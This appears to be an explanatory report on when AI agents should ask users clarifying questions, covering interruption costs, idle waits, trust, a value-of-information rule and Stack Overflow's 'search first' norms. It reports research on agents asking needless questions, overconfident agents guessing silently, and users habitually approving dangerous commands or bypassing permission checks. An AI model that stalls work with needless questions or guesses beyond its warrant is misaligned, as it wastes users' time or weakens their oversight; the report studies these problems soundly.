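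Rank can still matter when a junior employee is using the agent. If the agent asks which accounts count as old and the employee doesn't know, the employee has to ask the manager. The employee may find that embarrassing and type a guess instead. An agent could make this easier by accepting "I don't know" as an answer and drafting a short question for the employee to forward.

The six-country survey is a good argument against adjusting how often an agent asks according to the user's country or language. A developer who relied on Hofstede's scores would treat Mexican and Chinese users alike, but the Mexican and Chinese students in the survey were the furthest apart in how much of a downside they saw in asking. An agent can learn more from the individual user, who may say they want fewer questions, or may keep correcting mistakes that one question would have prevented.

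## What does a question cost the user of an AI agent?

An agent's question can save its user from correcting a mistake later, but the user has to stop and answer it. Pu and colleagues warn of interruption, delay and lost trust, but their LHAW tests couldn't measure these because a language model plays the user. Studies of real users suggest that a relevant question at the start of a task is only a small burden. Late questions can hold up the work for hours, and frequent requests for approval get people into the habit of approving them without reading them.

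### Interruption

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) tested how interruptions affect office work. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager and answered three batches of 12 emails. They worked through one batch undisturbed. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. The questions were about human resources in one of these batches and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

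People answered the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, taking about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, not counting the time spent on the supervisor's questions. They made no more errors, though their emails were slightly shorter. But on a 20-point scale, their average stress rose from 6.9 to over 9, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. The experiment didn't measure how long people took to resume, so it isn't the source of the often-quoted claim that it takes 23 minutes to get back to a task.

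Participants found questions about their human resources work as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs. An agent's question may therefore disturb users even when it concerns their current work, which is a reason to send three questions in one message rather than in three. However, one question per task is much less disruptive than one every two minutes. The participants also gained nothing by answering the supervisor, whereas someone who answers an agent should get a better result.

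Users can also lose attention by waiting for questions that never come. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Participants couldn't predict how long a run would take or whether the agent would need them. Ten often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and those who did often found their attention fragmented.

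If an agent reliably asked when it needed something, people would not have to keep watching it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users were more satisfied when a web-browsing agent involved them only as needed than when they had to monitor it continuously. Many programmers seem to want the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The share was 66% among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, and 40% among the others. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so it may not represent developers in general.

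Some user interruptions could also be a sign that the agent should have asked a question. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that the difference grows with task complexity. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupt in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic. Anthropic cautions that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. But when users interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to correct the agent or give it technical context it lacked. An earlier question might have got some of that information with less trouble.

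### Waiting

Suppose that at five in the afternoon, a manager asks an agent to archive old customer records. The manager needs the same few seconds to say which accounts count as old, whenever the agent asks. If the agent asks within a minute, the manager is still at the desk and thinking about the task. If it first asks at step 40, the manager may be on the train home, and the agent could sit idle until morning.

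These waits vary widely in real use. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, reports how long agents waited for the user's next message in a larger set of sessions. The median wait was 86 seconds, but one wait in ten lasted more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. Waits of over an hour made up roughly 90% of all idle time.

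These waits include every message from a user, so many of them followed finished work rather than a question. They still show that people usually reply quickly when they are present, and that nearly all the delay comes from the few times they are away. An agent is more likely to find its user present early in a run. Nine in ten requests took about 20 steps or fewer, so most never reach step 40, but people are most likely to leave long runs unattended.

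A long wait also makes the agent more expensive to resume. The company running the model stores its processing of the conversation so far, and reusing this costs about a tenth as much as processing the conversation again. If the user takes too long to reply, the stored work expires. Zhu and colleagues found that stored work mostly expired while an agent was waiting for a person. But an average request cost only about a dollar at list prices, so the hours lost to waiting usually matter more.

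A late answer may also be less useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* describes an experiment that removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. On one set of tasks, agents that were missing the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. Information about which data to use stayed helpful for longer, until about halfway. Some of these results come from only a handful of tasks. The information also arrived instantly, whereas a real agent might wait hours for it.

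An agent's idle time only matters if somebody needs the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 15 of the 20 agents it examined in detail could tolerate long processing times, and that some companies ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. A wait of a few minutes is minor when the alternative is days of human work, but not when the agent is talking to a customer by phone.

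Overnight runs are the hardest case. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wakes up to find that an agent has done eight hours of work. If that agent had stopped at midnight to ask a question, the user would have woken up to the question instead. The agent could have lost less time by continuing with work that didn't depend on the answer.

### Trust

The best evidence suggests that users don't think less of an agent that asks only a couple of good questions.

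In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements stated at the start.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
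| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The groups didn't clearly differ in how they rated their trust in the assistant or its ability to produce a suitable plan, so there was no sign that asking questions made it seem less able. Only 17% of those who answered questions thought answering them took extra effort.

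The bigger problem was that people checked the agent's answers less. One faulty answer recommended a lock the user could install without help, as they wanted, but it would take two weeks to arrive and they needed it within one. People who had answered the agent's questions accepted more faulty answers like this. They also accepted more correct answers, so part of the increase may reflect that the answers suited them better. They pointed out slightly fewer faults than the other group (30% against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

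More worryingly, the group that answered questions pointed out 37% of the faults in parts of the decision that the assistant hadn't asked about, but only 23% in parts that it had. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed something with the assistant, they may feel it is settled. With the customer records, a manager who has told the agent to archive closed accounts might not notice that it has included some with unpaid bills.

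This experiment can't test Pu and colleagues' warning about how *excessive* questions affect trust, because the assistant asked only two, which the researchers had picked for their usefulness. Research on search engines suggests that the quality of questions matters. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions worked better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefited most. A manager can easily answer "Closed accounts, or unused ones?", but to answer "Could you tell me more about what you need?" they have to work out what the agent doesn't know.

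*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction than average in web searches where people used an optional panel of clarifying choices. But people who found the panel unhelpful could ignore it, so the figure probably overstates the benefit of the questions. An agent that stops work until it gets an answer doesn't give its user that choice. Too many questions could plausibly erode users' trust, but none of these studies measured how trust changes as an agent keeps asking.

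### Approving without reading

People pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. This is a particular problem for permission prompts, where an agent asks for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

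An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If those figures reflect habituation, 50 routine prompts would make a user about 70% less likely to refuse a dangerous command.

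The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is so low that routine prompts don't seem to be a strong safeguard.

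Wu and colleagues found similar habits in their survey. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The share among other developers was 67%, which is not clearly higher. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

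People who get tired of prompts can also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. One reason is that frequent requests for approval keep users from starting a large task and walking away, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of an earlier test version.

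Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan covers much more of the job than a single command, so users probably give it more thought. Clarifying questions may also hold people's attention better than permission prompts, because users can't answer "closed or unused?" automatically. That advantage could disappear if the agent always marks one option as recommended and the user gets used to choosing it.

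Mandatory triggers like those hospitals use for calling a senior doctor would have the same weakness if an agent's developers set the thresholds too low. A manager who is asked once a month to approve a large change to the customer records will probably read the request, but one who gets 20 such requests a day may well approve the one that archives the wrong customers.

### Who bears the cost?

When an employee asks a question, the manager loses a minute and the employee risks losing face. Employees notice that risk most, so they often ask too little, as some did in Friess's experiment when a manager could see them.

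When an agent asks a question, the user bears the whole burden of answering it. An agent that considers only whether an answer would improve its work will ask too much, because almost any answer might help a little. But the user also bears the consequences of a wrong guess, and an agent that ignores both those consequences and the burden of answering has no reason to ask at all. A new employee who guesses wrong at least has to face the manager when customers complain.

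Developers therefore have to make the agent take account of the user's time as well as the result, and the next section gives a rule for weighing them. No single weight on the user's time will suit everyone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. A question is also more disruptive at some times of day than at others. An employee can see that the manager is on the phone and wait, but an agent usually can't tell whether its user is busy. A later section describes an experiment that gave agents this information.

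## When is a question worth asking?

Asking a question always takes some of the user's time. A wrong guess may do much more harm, but the agent may also guess right. To decide whether to ask, the agent can multiply the harm from a wrong guess by the chance of making one, then compare the result with the time the question would take. This is the simplest use of the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent gets an answer before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

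### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of people's time. An agent that guesses loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so it loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. An agent that asks loses *c*, if the answer settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

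The two sides are equal when *p* is 1 − *c*/*L*, the break-even certainty. An agent should guess if it is surer than this and ask if it is less sure.

Suppose the agent working on the customer records is 80% sure that "old" means "closed". A wrong guess would take 60 minutes to fix, and a question takes 5 minutes of the manager's time. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of repair work, so the agent should ask. Asking and guessing would take the same time on average if the agent's certainty were 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92.

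If the mistake can't be undone and loses the company 3,000 minutes, the break-even certainty rises to about 99.8%. Even an agent that is 99% sure should then ask, because a 1% chance of losing 3,000 minutes is an average loss of 30 minutes.

A question may not get a usable answer, because the manager may be away or may misunderstand it. If only 40% of questions get a usable answer and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, asking prevents 40% of the expected 12-minute loss, or 4.8 minutes. Asking takes 5 minutes, so guessing is slightly better. A clearer question that got a usable answer half the time would be worth asking, since it would prevent 6 minutes of loss.

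The rule also shows why a new employee might stay quiet. If the embarrassment of asking feels as bad as losing 10 minutes, asking feels like losing 15 minutes in all, which is more than the 12 it would save. The company would still be better off if the employee asked, since it doesn't bear the embarrassment.

*L* is small when the user can easily correct a wrong guess. If the manager could spot and reverse the wrong archiving in 10 minutes, guessing would take only 2 minutes of the manager's time on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called REVOIR that takes this into account. When simulated users (language models playing the user) could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR relied more on corrections, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods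 tested. But real users have to notice the mistake first, and many of those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted faulty answers unchanged.

### Which question should the agent ask?

An agent with several possible questions needs a more general version of the rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for language models:

1. The agent lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is.
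2. It finds the action with the best expected result given those probabilities.
3. For each question, it imagines the possible answers, updates the probabilities after each one, and finds the best action again.
4. It averages these new results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The improvement over acting now is the value of the question.
5. It asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

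A question has no value under this method if every possible answer leads to the same action. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses a related calculation to rank questions about written posts by estimating how much more complete each possible answer would make the post.

The best question isn't always the one that removes the most uncertainty. Suppose the agent also has to name the archive folder, and the manager is equally likely to want any of eight names. In information theory, the uncertainty about the name is 3 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for the meaning of "old". An agent trying to remove the most uncertainty would ask about the name. But renaming a folder takes a minute, so guessing the name wastes less than a minute on average, while guessing the meaning of "old" wastes 12 minutes.

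Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches by making a version of REVOIR that chose questions by expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version and another uncertainty-based method were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a separate test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

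A fact can also greatly affect the result without being worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company blending sweets. Its records contain outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting the glucose price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about it achieves nothing. Correcting the maltose price changes the best blend, so that price is worth asking about.

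Tang and colleagues gave agents 43 planning tasks and hid facts that changed the best plan, along with similar-sounding ones that didn't, to test whether agents could tell them apart. For example, one van might have to be back by 10:00, which changes the routes, and another by 10:40, which doesn't. Agents learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the lookalikes, so they were only slightly better than agents that asked indiscriminately. On 58% of tasks, the first plan from GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, couldn't be carried out. When it had all the facts from the start, its plans were close to the best possible, so the main problem was finding out the facts that mattered.

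Some facts matter only in combination. In one of these tasks, a 25-minute limit on passengers' rides made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the agent knew the other hidden facts. A method that looks only one question ahead could therefore dismiss the limit too early. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has this limitation, but considering every sequence of questions would take far too much computation.

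Higher stakes justify more questions. Dong and colleagues gave agents a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. Every question carried the same small penalty, and their agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

Across the whole game, when each question deducted 0.05 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using the value of information. The best alternative Dong and colleagues found, even after trying nine settings, scored 3.65. But when each question deducted 0.2 points, the agent scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have scored by never asking. Accurate estimates shouldn't make an agent do worse on average than never asking, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

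It's also a mistake to judge an agent only by how much it gains per question. In the LHAW tests, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the most overall, but gained the least per question on two of the three sets of tasks. This may be the right behaviour if questions are little trouble, because the rule is to keep asking as long as the next question is worth the trouble.

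### Training an agent to ask informative questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small language model, called the clarifier, to agents doing simulated customer-service work. After an agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order, the clarifier reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

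During training, the clarifier proposes several questions and a simulated customer answers them. The model then estimates how probable the customer's true goal is with and without each exchange. With *N* for the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the goal, the reward is

[log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)] / *N*

The clarifier gets a reward of zero for staying silent and a positive reward for a question whose answer makes the true goal more probable. Training makes it more likely to ask questions with higher rewards. In real use the goal is unknown, so the clarifier relies on what it has learned about which questions tend to be informative.

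In one example, a customer wanted to exchange some trainers for a grey leather pair and pay with a gift card. Asking whether they still wanted the grey pair earned a reward of −0.05, because they had already said so. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the answer revealed the gift card. A reward of 0.65 means the average probability per token nearly doubled.

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained clarifier more than four times its size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the agents completed an average of 23.0% of tasks. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose at first but then levelled off or fell, perhaps because irrelevant answers distracted the agent.

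These gains are small because even complete information helped little. One of the agents completed 15.4% of tasks without asking questions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18% when the customer explained everything at the start. Most of its failures must therefore have had causes other than missing information.

The reward measures only how informative an answer is, not how much damage a wrong guess would do or how much the question bothers the customer. The clarifier also asks only after the agent has used a tool, which can be too late. In one case, the agent upgraded a passenger's flight before the clarifier asked whether the $600 limit covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. Similarly, the clarifier might ask what "old" meant only after the agent had archived the customer records.

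*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used a similar measure of information but added a separate reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous. The trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions about financial tables and 26% of clear ones. It did much better than a model that had only been told it could ask, which asked more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the trained model's requests for clarification would still be unnecessary.

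### Separating an unclear request from a difficult task

An agent may be unsure because it doesn't know what the user wants or because the work is hard. For example, a manager can tell the agent which accounts count as old, but probably can't help it check whether its database query is correct. A single confidence score combines these two kinds of uncertainty.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent rates two things before each action, its confidence in that action and how incomplete the user's request is. An incompleteness score of 0 means the request has only one correct reading, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they haven't stated, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask if this score is at least 0.5. The method needs no training, only different instructions.

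Matsnev tested it on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a similar method that uses a single confidence score. An F1 score is at most 1 and is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones.

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
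|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Two scores worked better in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. But an agent that asked about every request would get an F1 score of about 0.67, because half the requests were incomplete. Only one of the five models beat that on the shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 did especially badly there, as only about a quarter of the requests it asked about were incomplete.

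Better F1 scores also did not reliably lead to more finished work. Across all of Matsnev's tests, including some with no details removed, average task success was 28.6% with the simplest single-score method and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev thinks the extra assessment takes reasoning away from the task. That is plausible, but the drop is small enough that it could be partly chance.

The threshold of 0.5 is also the same for choosing a shirt and deleting a database. Under the value-of-information rule, the agent should be far more certain before deleting the database. Two scores can help an agent notice that a question might be useful, but it still has to consider the stakes to decide whether to ask.

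### Where the rule breaks down

The agent's estimate of *p* may be badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate whether solutions to 100 programming tasks are correct, including solutions by the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. These are older models, and they were estimating success at the whole task, not whether they had understood the request. But similar overconfidence would lead an agent to ask too little. If it were 95% sure about the customer records when it should be 80% sure, it would expect guessing to waste 3 minutes instead of 12, and wouldn't ask.

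Developers can partly correct this by comparing an agent's past estimates with what happened. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the correction nearly eliminated the average error, but the model's scores barely distinguished successes from failures. Such a correction would improve an agent's estimate of how often it is wrong without helping it identify when, so the agent might ask about almost everything or almost nothing.

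Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for accurate confidence taught it to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. This could still help an agent decide when to ask, because an unclear instruction affects every attempt at a task.

An agent may also not realise that there is a choice to make. If it takes "old" to mean "closed" without considering another meaning, it effectively sets *p* at 1, and under the rule it will never ask. Wen and colleagues found that literature-search agents often failed to notice when a request lacked important information. They filled the gaps with assumptions from their training, and often carried on without asking even when they noticed. Their answers suited the researchers' needs less well, but the citations still supported the claims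 about as well, so a reader who checked them would have found little sign of the misunderstanding.

Finally, an agent rarely knows *L* or *c*. Dong and colleagues use the same *c* for every question, which they admit is a simplification, since the tenth interruption in an hour is surely worse than the first. But an agent often doesn't need precise figures. If it is 80% sure and a question takes 5 minutes, it only has to judge whether a mistake would waste more than 25 minutes.

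Rough estimates of *p* work less well when a mistake would be disastrous. If a mistake would lose 3,000 minutes, the agent has to distinguish between being 99.7% and 99.9% sure, and nothing in these studies suggests that current models can. For such actions, a mandatory trigger for asking is safer than the agent's own estimate.

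## How much should be looked up before asking?

When an agent isn't sure enough to guess, it may be able to find the answer in a file instead of asking the user. Programmers faced the same choice on internet forums, where the norm was to search before asking. The questions were public, so researchers could study how well that norm worked.

### Why did forums expect people to search first?

New members of Usenet, a network of discussion groups that started around 1980, kept asking the same questions. Regulars wrote the answers into files of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and expected newcomers to read them before posting. Later communities borrowed such rules. *Ask the Gang*, the help page of the online magazine Linux Gazette, draws heavily on the posting guidelines of a Usenet group about the programming language Perl.

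Raymond and Moen give the best-known advice on this in *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*. Before posting, they say, people should search the forum's archive and the web, read the manual and the FAQ, experiment, ask a skilled friend and, if they can program, read the source code. They should then report what they tried and, preferably, what they learned from it. The guide was circulating by September 2001, when Webster (2001) quoted its opening in *Eric S. Raymond*, written for a Linux news site. In Coding Horror's *Don't Ask Us Questions. We'll Just Ignore You*, Jeff Atwood joked that people had to read 10,289 words before they could ask anything.

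Atwood later made a related rule work on a much larger scale at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that he co-founded in 2008. Users vote questions up or down, and they can close a question that repeats an earlier one and link to the original.

The rule protects the time of the people who answer. Raymond and Moen write that expertise is abundant but experts' time is scarce, and most of those experts are volunteers. By late 2021, Stack Overflow had received 22 million questions, but only 2.45% of its 16 million users had contributed enough to count as experienced (Tickoo, Chauhan and Gupta, 2022, *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies*). A forum question also takes time from people who read it and can't help. If 100 of them spend ten seconds each, they spend nearly 17 minutes in total, on top of the time someone spends answering.

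Raymond and Moen say a good question describes what the person did, what happened and what they have already looked up. A question about code should include a minimal example, the shortest piece of code that still goes wrong. Cutting the code down makes the problem quicker to understand and sometimes reveals the mistake. The question should also start with the goal. If someone wants to replace all the colours in an image but asks only how to type a colour code into a drawing program, they may not hear about a better tool.

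### Did the rule drive newcomers away?

Stack Overflow (2018) admitted on its blog that too many people found the site hostile or elitist, especially new programmers, women and people of colour. New users got snarky comments for not explaining what they had tried, and downvotes for posting duplicates. The company didn't think laziness explained the duplicates, since searching takes less work than posting. A newcomer who doesn't know the usual name for a problem will have trouble finding earlier questions about it.

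The company planned to test a form for beginners with separate boxes for what they wanted to happen, what actually happened, the shortest code that reproduced the problem, and what they had tried. The form kept most of Raymond and Moen's requirements but explained them when people needed the explanation.

Established users had complaints too. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) describes their annoyance at "help vampires", who ask questions they could easily have resolved themselves. Skeet (2018), one of the site's leading contributors, argues in *Stack Overflow Culture* that closing a duplicate question can teach the asker that searching is worthwhile. But he adds that the asker may instead conclude that the moderators just like wielding power.

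*An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow* (Al Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that new users faced harsh moderation, closed or neglected questions, and unexplained downvotes. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met such obstacles. That figure needs to be compared with the rate for experienced users, since about half of all questions on the site had no accepted answer.

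Tickoo and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion. They found little bias against new users, because 72% of the answers from people in their first year were accepted. But that figure covers only newcomers' answers, and most complaints were about their questions. In the same data, people in their first year wrote 47% of all accepted answers, so the site stood to lose a lot by putting newcomers off.

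Explaining the rules seems to have helped only a little. In *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021), people who had read the site's introductory tour had a 52% chance of getting an accepted answer, compared with 59% for people who had accepted an answer to an earlier question of their own. Experience may have taught the second group to ask better questions. But the asker decides whether to accept an answer, so this group may also just be more likely to accept one.

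Open-source software projects also lose most of their newcomers, but it's unclear whether a lack of replies is the reason. In *Why Do Newcomers Abandon Open Source Software Projects?*, Steinmacher, Wiese and colleagues followed 67 people who joined the developers' mailing list of Hadoop, a data-processing project. Only 12 were still active after a year. Of those who asked questions, 30 of the 34 who got a reply left, as did 11 of the 13 who didn't. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect from getting a reply. The study found some evidence that people's decisions to leave depended on who answered them and what kind of answer they got.

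### What happened when chatbots arrived?

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month. The count excludes deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

The decline began before chatbots, and the monthly figure had already fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Tickoo and colleagues suggest that people had less need to ask because the site already held so many answers, which would mean that searching first was working. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against blaming AI for the whole decline after 2022, because the site's moderators went on strike in 2023. Still, the number of questions took more than eight years to halve before ChatGPT, and then fell by 84% in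 about two years. Moderators had long been strict, so chatbots are probably the main reason for the sudden drop.

Many of the missing questions were probably simple. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took Stack Overflow's survey. In it, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company as saying that developers now ask more advanced questions and come to check answers from AI. The company has good reason to describe the change this way, but it is also what we would expect if people ask a chatbot before they ask a forum.

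Studies disagree about who is leaving question-and-answer sites. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research by Du and colleagues on seven communities in Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch, while the core of regulars barely changed. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors, which found that users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. The two studies cover different communities, so both could be right.

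Private answers also leave less for the next person to find. Cornelißen points out that a public answer had a date, and often a comment that it no longer worked after a certain version. An answer in one person's chat has neither, and five colleagues who ask the same question may get five slightly different answers.

### When should an agent search first?

Let *s* be the cost of a search, *r* the probability that it finds the answer, and *c* the cost of asking, all in minutes. An agent that asks straight away spends *c*. If it searches first, it spends *s* and still has to ask whenever the search fails, so the expected cost is

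*s* + (1 − *r*)*c*

This is less than *c* when

*s* < *r* × *c*

Suppose an agent needs to know which customer records count as "old". A search takes 1 minute and has a 50% chance of finding the answer, while asking takes 5 minutes. Searching first then takes 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 minutes on average, and it saves time whenever the chance of success is above 20%. This assumes that the agent is too unsure to guess, so it will ask if the search fails.

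A new employee might need 20 minutes for the same search. The search would save the manager an average of 2.5 minutes, so the company would be better off if the employee just asked. The forums' rule makes more sense when an expert's time is worth far more than the asker's, or when a question takes up many people's time. An office newcomer who follows the rule strictly will probably search for too long.

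An agent can also search for too long. It will usually try the most promising places first, so later searches are less likely to succeed, and it should apply the rule again before each one. If the policy folder has nothing, a 25% chance of finding the answer in old tickets is worth another minute, since it saves 1.25 minutes on average. A 10% chance of finding it in the chat archive saves only half a minute on average, so the agent should ask instead.

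In these figures, a minute of the agent's time counts the same as a minute of the manager's. A minute spent on a search that interrupts nobody should count for less, which favours searching more. However, a long search delays the question, and the manager may have left by the time the agent asks.

### Can agents learn to make this comparison?

Many agents follow a fixed habit instead. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) point out that ChatGPT's Deep Research always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, while the programming agent SWE-agent starts by reading the existing code. Their method of the same name first estimates relevant probabilities, such as the chance that the model already knows an answer. It adds these estimates to the model's instructions, and the model then reasons about whether to look further or act.

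Ding and colleagues first tried this on a game with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The model can open a box to check it, which shrinks the eventual prize by a known fraction, or bet on an unopened one. It should bet if a check would halve the prize and one box has an 80% chance of containing it, but check if that would take only a tenth of the prize and no box is above 40%. When given the probabilities, a small model, Qwen3-8B, matched the strategy the researchers had calculated as best in 94% of games. Without them it did so in 23%, though nobody can calculate the best move without knowing the odds. It is fairer to compare the 94% with the same model's result when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason before answering, which was only 20%.

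The second test used 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The model could answer from memory or look for a relevant text first. A correct answer scored 1 from memory but only 0.1 to 0.65 after a search, varying by question. The model's confidence estimates were very inaccurate, so Ding and colleagues used its past results to correct them before giving them back to the model.

| Strategy | Searched | Correct | Average score |
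|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without estimates | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Letting the model decide was clearly better than a fixed habit, but the estimates added only 0.01. The test also penalized searching very heavily. Given the accuracies in the table, always searching would beat never searching if the penalty were below about 61% of the score. An agent that can read a company's files in seconds faces a much smaller penalty, so always searching briefly should work fairly well for it.

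In the third test, the model had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test one detail of the format at a time, or write code based on its best guess and see whether it worked. Ordinary training by trial and error produced a model that always tested first, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. With estimates of the format based on the file's name, the trained model adapted to the relative penalties, and its average score rose from 0.259 to 0.268. It was slightly less accurate (99.1% instead of 99.7%) because it ran fewer tests.

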